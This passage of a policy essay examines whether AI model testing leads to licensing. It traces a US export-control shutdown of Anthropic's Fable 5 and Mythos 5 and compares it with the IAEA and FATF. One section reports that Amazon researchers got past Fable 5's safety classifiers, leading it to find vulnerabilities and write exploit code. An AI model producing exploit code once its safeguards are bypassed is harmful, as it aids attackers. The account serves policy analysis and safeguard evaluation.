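Some lawyers doubted that the framework would stay voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) wrote that the new arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". A legal commentary published by Mondaq said that a company that stayed out might attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Neither could cite an example, because the framework did not yet exist.

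Another limit of the order turned out to matter more. Section 3(c) covers only what officials may build on section 3, and a later clause preserves the powers that Congress has already given to government departments, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

CAISI lost influence under the order. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that Trump divided responsibility for testing among security agencies, including the NSA, instead of giving CAISI the central role. It also says that, days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The government's most experienced testers thus lost influence to agencies that already had power, contrary to critics' expectation that a testing body will use its expertise to gain a larger mandate. Anyone worried about state control still has reason for concern,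 because a spy agency's classified tests are harder to challenge than a standards agency's published ones.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extensive safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

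Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to have a government licence to use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans. It explained the decision that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

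The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company, confidentially and without public consultation, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined its legal basis. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, such as China and Russia. Yet his letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had enabled. He also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. To reach foreigners already in the United States,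 he needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's country.

The weakest part of this legal argument is the idea that someone using a chatbot receives technology. The user types a prompt and reads an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best argument is that access might gradually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But a determined engineer can also work backwards from a finished computer program to its source code, and the deemed export rule still exempts finished programs. Harvard Law Review judged the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

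Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was a little more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter became public, he called the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, and a model's answers could include instructions for a cyberattack. However, he doubted that using a model remotely is an export in itself. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law was insufficient.

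The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the court may no longer have a reason to decide the question.

This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Just Security noted that Commerce had already used this type of letter fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

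### The evidence, and CAISI's part in it

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein reported the administration's version as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Lutnick acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

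Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But the comparison comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. The Center for AI Safety also argued, fairly, that Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards would have been a legitimate concern for the government.

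No public evidence links the order to a CAISI test. Before the launch, several groups, including the US government and Britain's AISI, spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic then released the model. The finding that led to the shutdown came from a private company.

CAISI did have a part in how the shutdown ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI's researchers then tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness had prompted the order.

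Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them, and provide computing power for their research. Lutnick reportedly kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke these promises. This comes close to the definition of a de facto binding rule, since there is a penalty (the loss of foreign customers and perhaps of all customers) and the company has already experienced it. But Anthropic's motives were mixed. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the order and had publicly said it wanted more government involvement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

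*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This was formally only a request, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days.

### The White House accord

In September the administration went back to voluntary promises. On the 29th, a week after Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with him. Their four-point plan, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, relies on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the plan is voluntary and also covers oversight by company boards. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*,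 the plan keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The task force is probably the Super Intelligence Force, which a White House official had held up as an alternative to France's plan for the G7. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quoted the White House statement on what the companies had agreed:

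- By 31 December 2026, they will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models.
- By the same day, they will announce a process for putting controls in place, so that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

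The third commitment lets each company write its own minimum standard, and the fourth is only an aim. The companies also hire their own auditors. The published commitments include no penalty for missing a date and no role for CAISI. Still, the government now sets deadlines for safety work inside private companies, which it did not do when the institute opened in 2023. In January, it will be fairly easy to check whether each signatory has named an auditor.

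### Where the power came from

Testing may have given the state its means of control, and the evidence for this comes mostly from what happened after the June order. The government could use CAISI's tests to check Anthropic's repairs. A government that can check repairs can impose a short ban, where otherwise it might have to choose between a permanent ban and none. That could make such orders more common. Anthropic has also described much of the sequence that critics fear, and approved of it. It hoped its work with government testers would become the basis of rules for the whole industry, and even the start of a template for global coordination. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before Lutnick's letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found the risks unacceptable.

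On the other reading, the state used powers it already had, and no international body was involved. This explains the order itself much better. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, five years before the AI Safety Institute existed. Without the institute or the Network, Amazon could still have reported its finding and Lutnick could still have sent the same letter. But CAISI could not have taken a product off the market without export controls, even if it had run another 40 evaluations.

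The closest case to mission creep was in export control. Lutnick applied a law about sending technology abroad to the mere use of a model, with no new decision by Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. Congress could still choose licensing openly, which would be authorised expansion rather than mission creep. One bill before it would require evaluations of certain models before release, and Rozenshtein wanted legislators to set standards and a defined process if the government was going to switch models on and off.

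One American official's order also cut off Fable 5 for users around the world, and neither they nor their governments had a say. Kratsios warns that an international body might take decisions about AI away from nations, but here a single nation decided for everyone else. The accelerationist complaint fits this case better because it applies to restraint from any source. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, criticised the order and argued that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints.

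The American government has not gone further because companies objected to a 90-day review, Trump was afraid of losing ground to China, and the legal basis of the June order was doubtful. Rozenshtein also observed that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. These obstacles depend on current politics. The testing programme's only formal barrier to licensing is section 3(c), which did not apply to the law that Lutnick used. Keeping model testing from leading to licensing in the United States would require limiting the export control power as well.

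## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspections that grew by treaty

Lutnick's order drew on a power that Congress had granted years before, so the IAEA is a better test of whether an international body can gain powers of its own. In 1957 its inspectors could visit only projects that the agency had helped with or that governments had asked it to watch. They now check declared nuclear material in almost every country without nuclear weapons.

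### An ambitious plan, then a modest agency

Nuclear governance began with a proposal for far more control than the IAEA ever received. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, proposing an international authority that would control the raw materials for bombs and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the episode in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of those works concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance.

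In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan. Governments would give some of their fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. An international conference adopted the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

An annex to the Statute set up a Preparatory Commission of 18 governments to plan the first budget and recruit staff. The commission had to dissolve once the agency's own governing bodies were in place. It led to a stronger institution only because governments had already agreed to create one.

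The IAEA Statute requires the agency to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve a military purpose. The checks against military use are called safeguards and include accounting, cameras, seals and inspections. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to anyone who works with the material. But these rights apply only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards, so the Statute does not require a country that builds a reactor without the agency's help to accept them.

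India's delegation objected in 1956 that safeguards would fall on poorer countries that needed assistance, while the nuclear powers would escape them.

### Checking one reactor at a time

The agency never became the fuel supplier that Eisenhower had imagined, because the United States, the Soviet Union and others preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly. It therefore had few projects of its own to inspect. Safeguards spread through these sales, because suppliers wanted to know that buyers were not making bombs. In the 1960s the United States began transferring the inspections under its bilateral agreements to the agency.

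To do this work, the agency needed standard rules approved by its Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The Board adopted the first set in 1961, for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. A fuller document, INFCIRC/66 (short for "information circular"), followed in 1965. Later revisions covered plants that extract plutonium from used fuel and plants that make new fuel. The Soviet Union and India resisted the early rules, but the Soviet Union changed its position in 1963.

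The new rules applied only where a state had signed an agreement for a particular reactor or shipment. Inspectors could then examine its records, count its fuel and track the plutonium it produced. They had no right to look at anything else in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this type.

### From single reactors to whole countries

The largest expansion of inspections came from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union mostly drafted. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under Article III, every member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, though they later voluntarily offered some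 facilities for inspection.

Each state had to ratify the treaty and then conclude its own agreement with the agency. About 50 governments helped write the model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, worried about cost and commercial secrets. The model reflects their concerns: it limits routine inspectors to agreed "strategic points" in a plant and caps the number of days they may spend there.

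Inspectors could now check a country's accounts for all its declared nuclear material, but their ordinary access to each site was narrower than Article XII had allowed. Governments had narrowed that access as part of the bargain that extended the system to more countries.

The model also had a weakness that its drafters knew about. Inspectors spent nearly all their time verifying what a state had declared. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if inspectors suspected that something was missing, but it had little experience doing this.

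### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections of its declared material, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and sent inspectors with much wider rights. They found a large undeclared effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspectors had no right to enter.

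This showed that checking declarations was not enough. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections in states with comprehensive agreements, a power already contained in the 1971 model agreement.

The agency tried to use the power in North Korea a year later. The country's agreement with the agency had come into force in 1992, and the agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had reported. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

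The Board reported the breach to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, then left for good in 2003. The agency's most confrontational attempt to use an existing power thus ended with it losing all access to the country. Its leaflet *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return "if and when requested" among the agency's priorities.

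### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA's staff proposed stronger safeguards in Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and its planned length of two years. They sorted their ideas by the authority each one needed. The agency could adopt some immediately, such as taking environmental samples where inspectors already had access. Others needed a new legal agreement.

This sorting matters for the charge of mission creep because it shows that the staff asked for a larger role, as critics would expect, but did not treat a crisis as permission to take one. For the measures that needed new authority, the Board set up a committee open to member states, which negotiated for almost a year. In May 1997 the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol.

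A state with a protocol in force must report much more, including its uranium mines, its exports of specialised equipment and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit the places it reports, usually on 24 hours' notice. They can also visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes on two hours' notice if they are already on site. The visits are meant to uncover hidden activity, which the older system was bad at finding. To protect commercial secrets, states can still restrict what inspectors see.

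The Board's vote did not bind any state to the protocol, so each government decided whether and when to join. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Australia signed on the day the Board approved its protocol in September 1997 and had it in force by December. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria did not sign until 2018 and had still not brought it into force at the end of 2024.

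### What the staff can change without a signature

Some changes since 1997 have not needed a new treaty. Agency staff now decide how closely to inspect a country partly by working out how it could get material for a bomb and how long that would take. Routes that would take two years or less get more attention than routes that would take five. Some governments, including Russia, questioned this approach in the early 2010s because it seemed to give the staff room to treat states differently.

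In response, the secretariat maintains in the director general's report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), that the revised procedure leaves every state's rights and obligations unchanged. By mid-2025 the staff had applied it to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits had stayed the same or fallen. The revision is the closest the IAEA comes to mission creep, since officials made a significant choice about how to use their powers. But they consulted members of the Board, and inspectors still can't go anywhere that a state's agreement doesn't allow.

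The IAEA's dealings with small countries show the limits of its staff's discretion. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most inspections. According to the IAEA's website, the Board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. But it could not impose the new text on states that had signed the old one. Thirteen still had the original in mid-2025, although the secretariat had been urging them to change it for years. The secretariat could stop issuing conclusions about whether their nuclear material was in peaceful use, but that may put little pressure on a country with no reactors.

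### The system today

As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the same report. Excluding the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan, about 183 states had comprehensive agreements. These include North Korea, whose agreement is not carried out in practice. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

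The Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, but not in 47 others that had a safeguards agreement. Some of the 47 have simply not acted, while others object. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have long declined to sign. Brazil argues that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm, and it already accepts inspections by an agency it runs jointly with Argentina. Iran applied the protocol provisionally for several years and stopped in 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

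Even where a protocol is in force, the agency can take years to reach its strongest conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. According to the EU's statement, 75 states had this result and 63 were still being evaluated.

The agency employs about 2,500 people, according to CNN, though many of them work on power, medicine, farming or safety. *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* (heise online) reports 350 inspectors. That number is best taken as approximate, since the article's budget figure doesn't match the agency's. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits and operated nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

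*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. It also records that the secretariat asked for a budget that kept up with prices, but member states agreed only to the same amount as in 2025, a cut of 3.8 per cent a year from the proposal. The EU warned in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (European Union, 2026) that repeated budgets of this kind "entail real cuts", while the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing. Some members also pay late. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the EU complained that €124.2 million of regular contributions was outstanding, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment.

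The agency's record poorly fits the idea of a bureaucracy that turns expertise into ever more resources. Its workload has grown because states signed agreements, and those states have refused to fund it in full.

### What the agency never gained

National regulators, not the agency, decide whether a company may build or run a reactor, and they write the safety rules it has to follow. The agency publishes safety standards, but under the Statute it can apply them only to its own operations, to projects it assists and where a state requests it. The regulation that Thierer and Kratsios blame for holding nuclear power back therefore came mostly from national governments.

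The Statute gave the agency something close to a licensing power. For the projects it covers, Article XII allows the agency to examine and approve a reactor's design, approve the method for reprocessing used fuel, and require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it. These are the agency's boldest powers and it has had them from the start, but it has made little use of them because states got reactors and fuel elsewhere. Governments discussed an international plutonium store around 1980 but could not agree on one.

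Accidents have not given the agency control over safety. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. The convention leaves responsibility with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant, and members review one another's reports at regular meetings. It does help critics in one respect, because it obliges each member to have a national licensing system and to prohibit running a plant without a licence. An international agreement can therefore require licensing without creating an international licensor. Most members already licensed their plants, so the requirement changed less than it might appear to, but a similar treaty for AI would change a great deal.

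Fukushima is stronger evidence against the claim that a crisis leads to control. After the 2011 accident, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that it send experts to check randomly chosen plants. Governments kept such reviews voluntary. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make safety upgrades compulsory. Several countries, including the United States, opposed this, and in 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

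The agency also cannot punish a state by itself, except by withdrawing its help or suspending the state's membership rights. Under Article XII, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and informs the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty.

Iran shows how little force this can have. After the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities but otherwise provided "neither reports nor access", according to an IAEA (2026) statement in March. Before the conflict it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and it has not told the agency how much is left or where it is. The inspectors' return depended on a deal between Washington and Tehran. In June 2026 the director general, Rafael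 Grossi, said that an interim accord gave his inspectors access, while Iranian officials said that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

American diplomats have been among those asking for a stronger agency here. Two months after Kratsios rejected centralised control of AI at the Security Council, they urged the Board in the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to give Grossi "a clear and comprehensive mandate" on Iran. As with the Network, the administration seems to object mainly to bodies that could overrule it, a narrower principle than the one Kratsios stated.

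### Consent, and the price of withholding it

Critics of AI bodies can make a good case from this history. Between 1957 and 1997 the agency went from inspecting a handful of projects to looking for secret facilities. After Iraq, the staff asked for more authority and had a programme ready within two years. The governments that signed the Statute in 1956 were not voting for the system that existed four decades later.

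Defenders can answer that every government had a chance to refuse each addition to inspections. Under the IAEA's Statute, an amendment takes effect for all members once two-thirds of them have accepted it, and a member that disagrees can avoid it only by leaving. But the three amendments that the IAEA lists as in force, from 1963, 1973 and 1989, all concerned the Board of Governors. Members instead extended inspections through separate agreements, which bind only the states that conclude them.

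The defence is weaker on whether states remained free to refuse. The NPT initially bound its members for 25 years. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, a decision the treaty allowed a majority to make for everyone. A state could still withdraw with three months' notice, but few would want to do so as North Korea did.

Trade restrictions added a more tangible penalty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, decided in 1992 that its members should sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India, which had never joined the NPT, lost access to most of the market. In 2011 the group also made the Additional Protocol a normal condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but allowed an alternative that suited Argentina and Brazil.

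Comprehensive safeguards became binding in practice on countries that wanted to buy nuclear technology, because exporting governments withheld it from those that refused them. The IAEA's staff could not have achieved this. The exporters could also waive the requirement, as they did for India in 2008 under American pressure. The Commerce Department's control over Fable 5 similarly depended on its ability to cut off supply. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would deliberately copy this arrangement.

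The nuclear case therefore supports only part of the objection to the forecast about AI. A technical body can gain far more intrusive powers within a few decades, and states outside it can come under real pressure to accept its rules. But the agency's powers stopped well short of deciding what may be built or operated, and it still depends on governments for access, money and enforcement.

### Would an "IAEA for AI" work the same way?

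In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international AI body similar to the IAEA, and researchers have discussed the idea since. According to most of the analyses Hatz reviews, some of the IAEA's functions would be useful to borrow, such as setting standards and checking compliance. Most also stress how much AI differs from nuclear technology.

The most common doubt about inspecting AI is what inspectors would count. A state can account for uranium and plutonium by weight, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Some researchers answer that inspectors could count advanced chips instead. Belfield points out that chip suppliers are more concentrated than those in the nuclear trade, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Baker, whose work is included in Hatz's review, argues that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if it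 focuses on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and counting them does not help once a developer has released a model's weights.

Expanding inspections by treaty is also slow. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the approval of the Additional Protocol, and dozens of states still don't have one in force. These delays came largely from the need for states' consent, which also makes the agency acceptable. If an AI agency waited for consent, it might be checking systems that nobody uses any more, but acting without it would bring the agency closer to what Kratsios fears.

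Private companies also play a larger role in AI than they did in early nuclear programmes, which governments mostly controlled. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and an AI agency would probably have to do the same and rely on each state to open its companies' data centres to inspectors.

Finally, governments disagree about the danger of AI. Several authors in the review contrast this with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. That contrast can be overdone, since the Baruch Plan failed within a few years of Hiroshima even though governments had seen what the bomb could do. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. They see no similar understanding about AI yet.

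Hatz still finds some use in the analogy. It can help people see which nuclear methods would fail for AI, and it reminds them that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology. It is less helpful as a template, and many of the authors would rather combine features of several institutions.

One difference between nuclear and AI inspections bears directly on the American objection. The nuclear powers wrote the NPT so that comprehensive inspections would apply only to other countries. The United States chooses which of its civilian facilities to offer for inspection and can exclude any for national security reasons. But most advanced AI models come from the United States and China, so an AI agency that exempted them would miss most of what it was meant to check. Including them would require both governments to accept comprehensive inspections, which neither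 has ever accepted from the IAEA.

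## The Financial Action Task Force: recommendations that became hard to refuse

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, has grown without any treaty, whereas the IAEA needed a new agreement for nearly every power it gained. The FATF can't fine a bank or give orders to a government, and its mandate creates no legal rights or obligations. Even so, about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations, though most of them have no vote on them. The FATF is the best precedent for the fear that voluntary AI standards will become hard to refuse.

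### A study group with a one-year life

G7 leaders created the task force in Paris in July 1989 to stop drug cartels from moving their profits through ordinary banks. They asked it to study how criminals laundered money, review what governments were already doing and propose further measures. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an official history, the task force started with 16 members (the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight others) and a full-time staff of three. Its first mandate lasted one year.

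Within a year the members had agreed on the Forty Recommendations, which advised governments to make money laundering a crime, have banks check who their customers were, and help one another's investigators. In September 1991 France, Sweden and Britain volunteered for the first mutual evaluations, in which experts from other member countries examine how well a government carries out the recommendations. By 1993 nearly every member had made it a crime to launder drug money.

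Some of the early standards followed what members were already doing. In 1994, for example, 19 members required their banks to report suspicious transactions, but the task force did not add this to its standards until 1996. The members considered a blacklist but decided against it. In 1995 the task force was still voluntary, temporary and very small, though it would later push countries on every continent to rewrite their criminal law.

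### Rules for countries without a vote

In 2000 the task force began to publish the names of non-member countries and territories it considered "non-cooperative", and it named 23 in two years. Many of these countries were members of the IMF and the World Bank, which were uneasy about the approach. In 2002 the task force agreed to stop adding names while the two institutions tried out their own assessments. But by 2004 both were using the task force's method, and in 2007 the task force set up a new review group, whose work led to the lists in use today.

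The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses whose governments have agreed to a plan for fixing them. The blacklist is for the worst cases. FATF asks all governments to have their banks examine dealings with blacklisted countries more closely and, in extreme cases, to restrict those dealings. The blacklist consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF calls for the harshest measures only against the first two, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The grey list had 22 countries in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). FATF added two countries and removed two in June, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2026), then removed four in October, leaving 18.

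A country cannot avoid review by staying out of the system. Under the criteria in the 2019 history, the task force could review a country that had done badly in an evaluation, had been nominated by a member, had delayed publishing its results, or did not belong to any of the nine regional bodies that apply the same standards around the world.

The task force and its regional bodies together covered 205 jurisdictions in 2019. Of these, 36 were full members, alongside the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Saudi Arabia and Indonesia have since joined, making 40 members in all, and the other members suspended Russia in 2023. Non-members can comment on draft evaluations, and their regional bodies attend the Plenary, which decides on standards and listings. But the Plenary decides by consensus of its members, so the rules for more than 160 jurisdictions are still set by a group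 they do not belong to. A listed country can later become a member, as Russia and Israel did after being on the first blacklist in 2000.

### From a listing to a new law

Côte d'Ivoire, which belongs to the West African regional body but not to the task force, left the grey list on 30 October 2026. Its case, as reported in allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), shows how a recommendation becomes a national rule.

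1. Experts from other governments evaluate a country about once every ten years, first on paper and then in person. They rate its laws against the recommendations and judge how well the laws work.
2. The Plenary decides whether to list the country. It put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list in October 2024, and the Ivorian government agreed to a plan covering bank supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement.
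3. Regulators elsewhere tell their banks. In the United States, a bureau of the Treasury alerts them, and American law already obliges a bank to consider a foreign country's controls when it holds an account for a bank there.
4. Foreign banks look harder at payments to and from the country, which can make them slower and more expensive. Some may decide that a small market is no longer worth the trouble.
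5. Less foreign money comes in, or it costs more. Local banks lose business and press their politicians for new laws.
6. The government makes the changes. Côte d'Ivoire improved access to information about who owns companies and prosecuted more money laundering. Inspectors then visited, and the Plenary took the country off the list.

The only step the task force takes alone is listing a country, which means publishing its name. Any duty on American banks to make extra checks comes from American law. National Law Review notes that a grey-listing does not by itself require them to make those checks on every customer connected with the country. A listing matters because governments and banks choose to use their own power to act on it.

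### What a listing costs

The fourth and fifth steps are the hardest to prove, because a country with weak financial controls often has other problems that would put off investors anyway.

The best-known evidence that listing works through banks comes from the political scientist Julia Morse. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that international banks moved money away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Her estimate, based on quarterly figures on cross-border banking from 2010 to 2015, amounts to a fall of about 14 per cent in a listed country's cross-border bank liabilities, compared with a median fall of about 10 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. According to a UCLA summary of her later book, local banks in listed countries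 lobby strongly for new laws once foreign lending shrinks.

Two IMF economists, Kida and Paetzold (2021), reached a similar conclusion about investment in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They used machine learning to help choose which other economic influences to control for, and found a statistically significant fall in capital inflows, averaging 7.6 per cent of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that inflows fell by less, between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and finds a weaker and less certain effect on outflows. Records from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, also suggest a modest effect. Newly grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change.

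Others doubt any general effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets enforce the standards. They later re-examined Morse's figures and found that gaps in the data had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they restored the missing countries and added 88 that had never been listed, the estimated fall shrank to between 2 and 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no reliable effect on foreign direct investment, investors' purchases of shares and bonds, or World Bank aid.

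Their result is less conclusive than it sounds. They also applied a newer statistical method for cases where countries join a list at different times, which gave a range from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent. Morse's 14 per cent lies well inside that range, so the method could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Case-Ruchala and Nance drew on interviews with specialists to explain why the effect might be small. Banks consult dozens of lists, many of which disagree, and buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist firms. A list of countries is crude by comparison. There is also evidence that investors don't always treat a listing as bad news. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found that in recent years grey-listing was correlated with some good outcomes, including higher stock market value and fewer bad loans. Since 2016 the task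 force has grey-listed only countries that had committed to reform, so investors may have come to expect listed countries to improve.

Governments act on the lists, even though the financial penalty is in dispute. Billingslea (2019), the task force's president at the time, said in his speech *FATF Ministerial Meeting* that 96 countries passed legislation on terrorist financing after the task force examined the laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions in 2015 and 2016. He also said that 55 of the 69 jurisdictions publicly identified by then had made the necessary reforms. The official history gives 44, which is still a majority. In the Philippines and Thailand, officials and industry groups argued for new laws because they feared a listing.

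If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, much of the pressure comes from a widely shared belief, which few have checked, that countries suffer if they don't comply. This makes it harder to say whether the recommendations are de facto binding. Compliance is easy to find, but the consequences of refusing are probably real for some countries and exaggerated for others. Because a finance minister cannot know in advance which group their country is in, the threat can change the law without being carried out.

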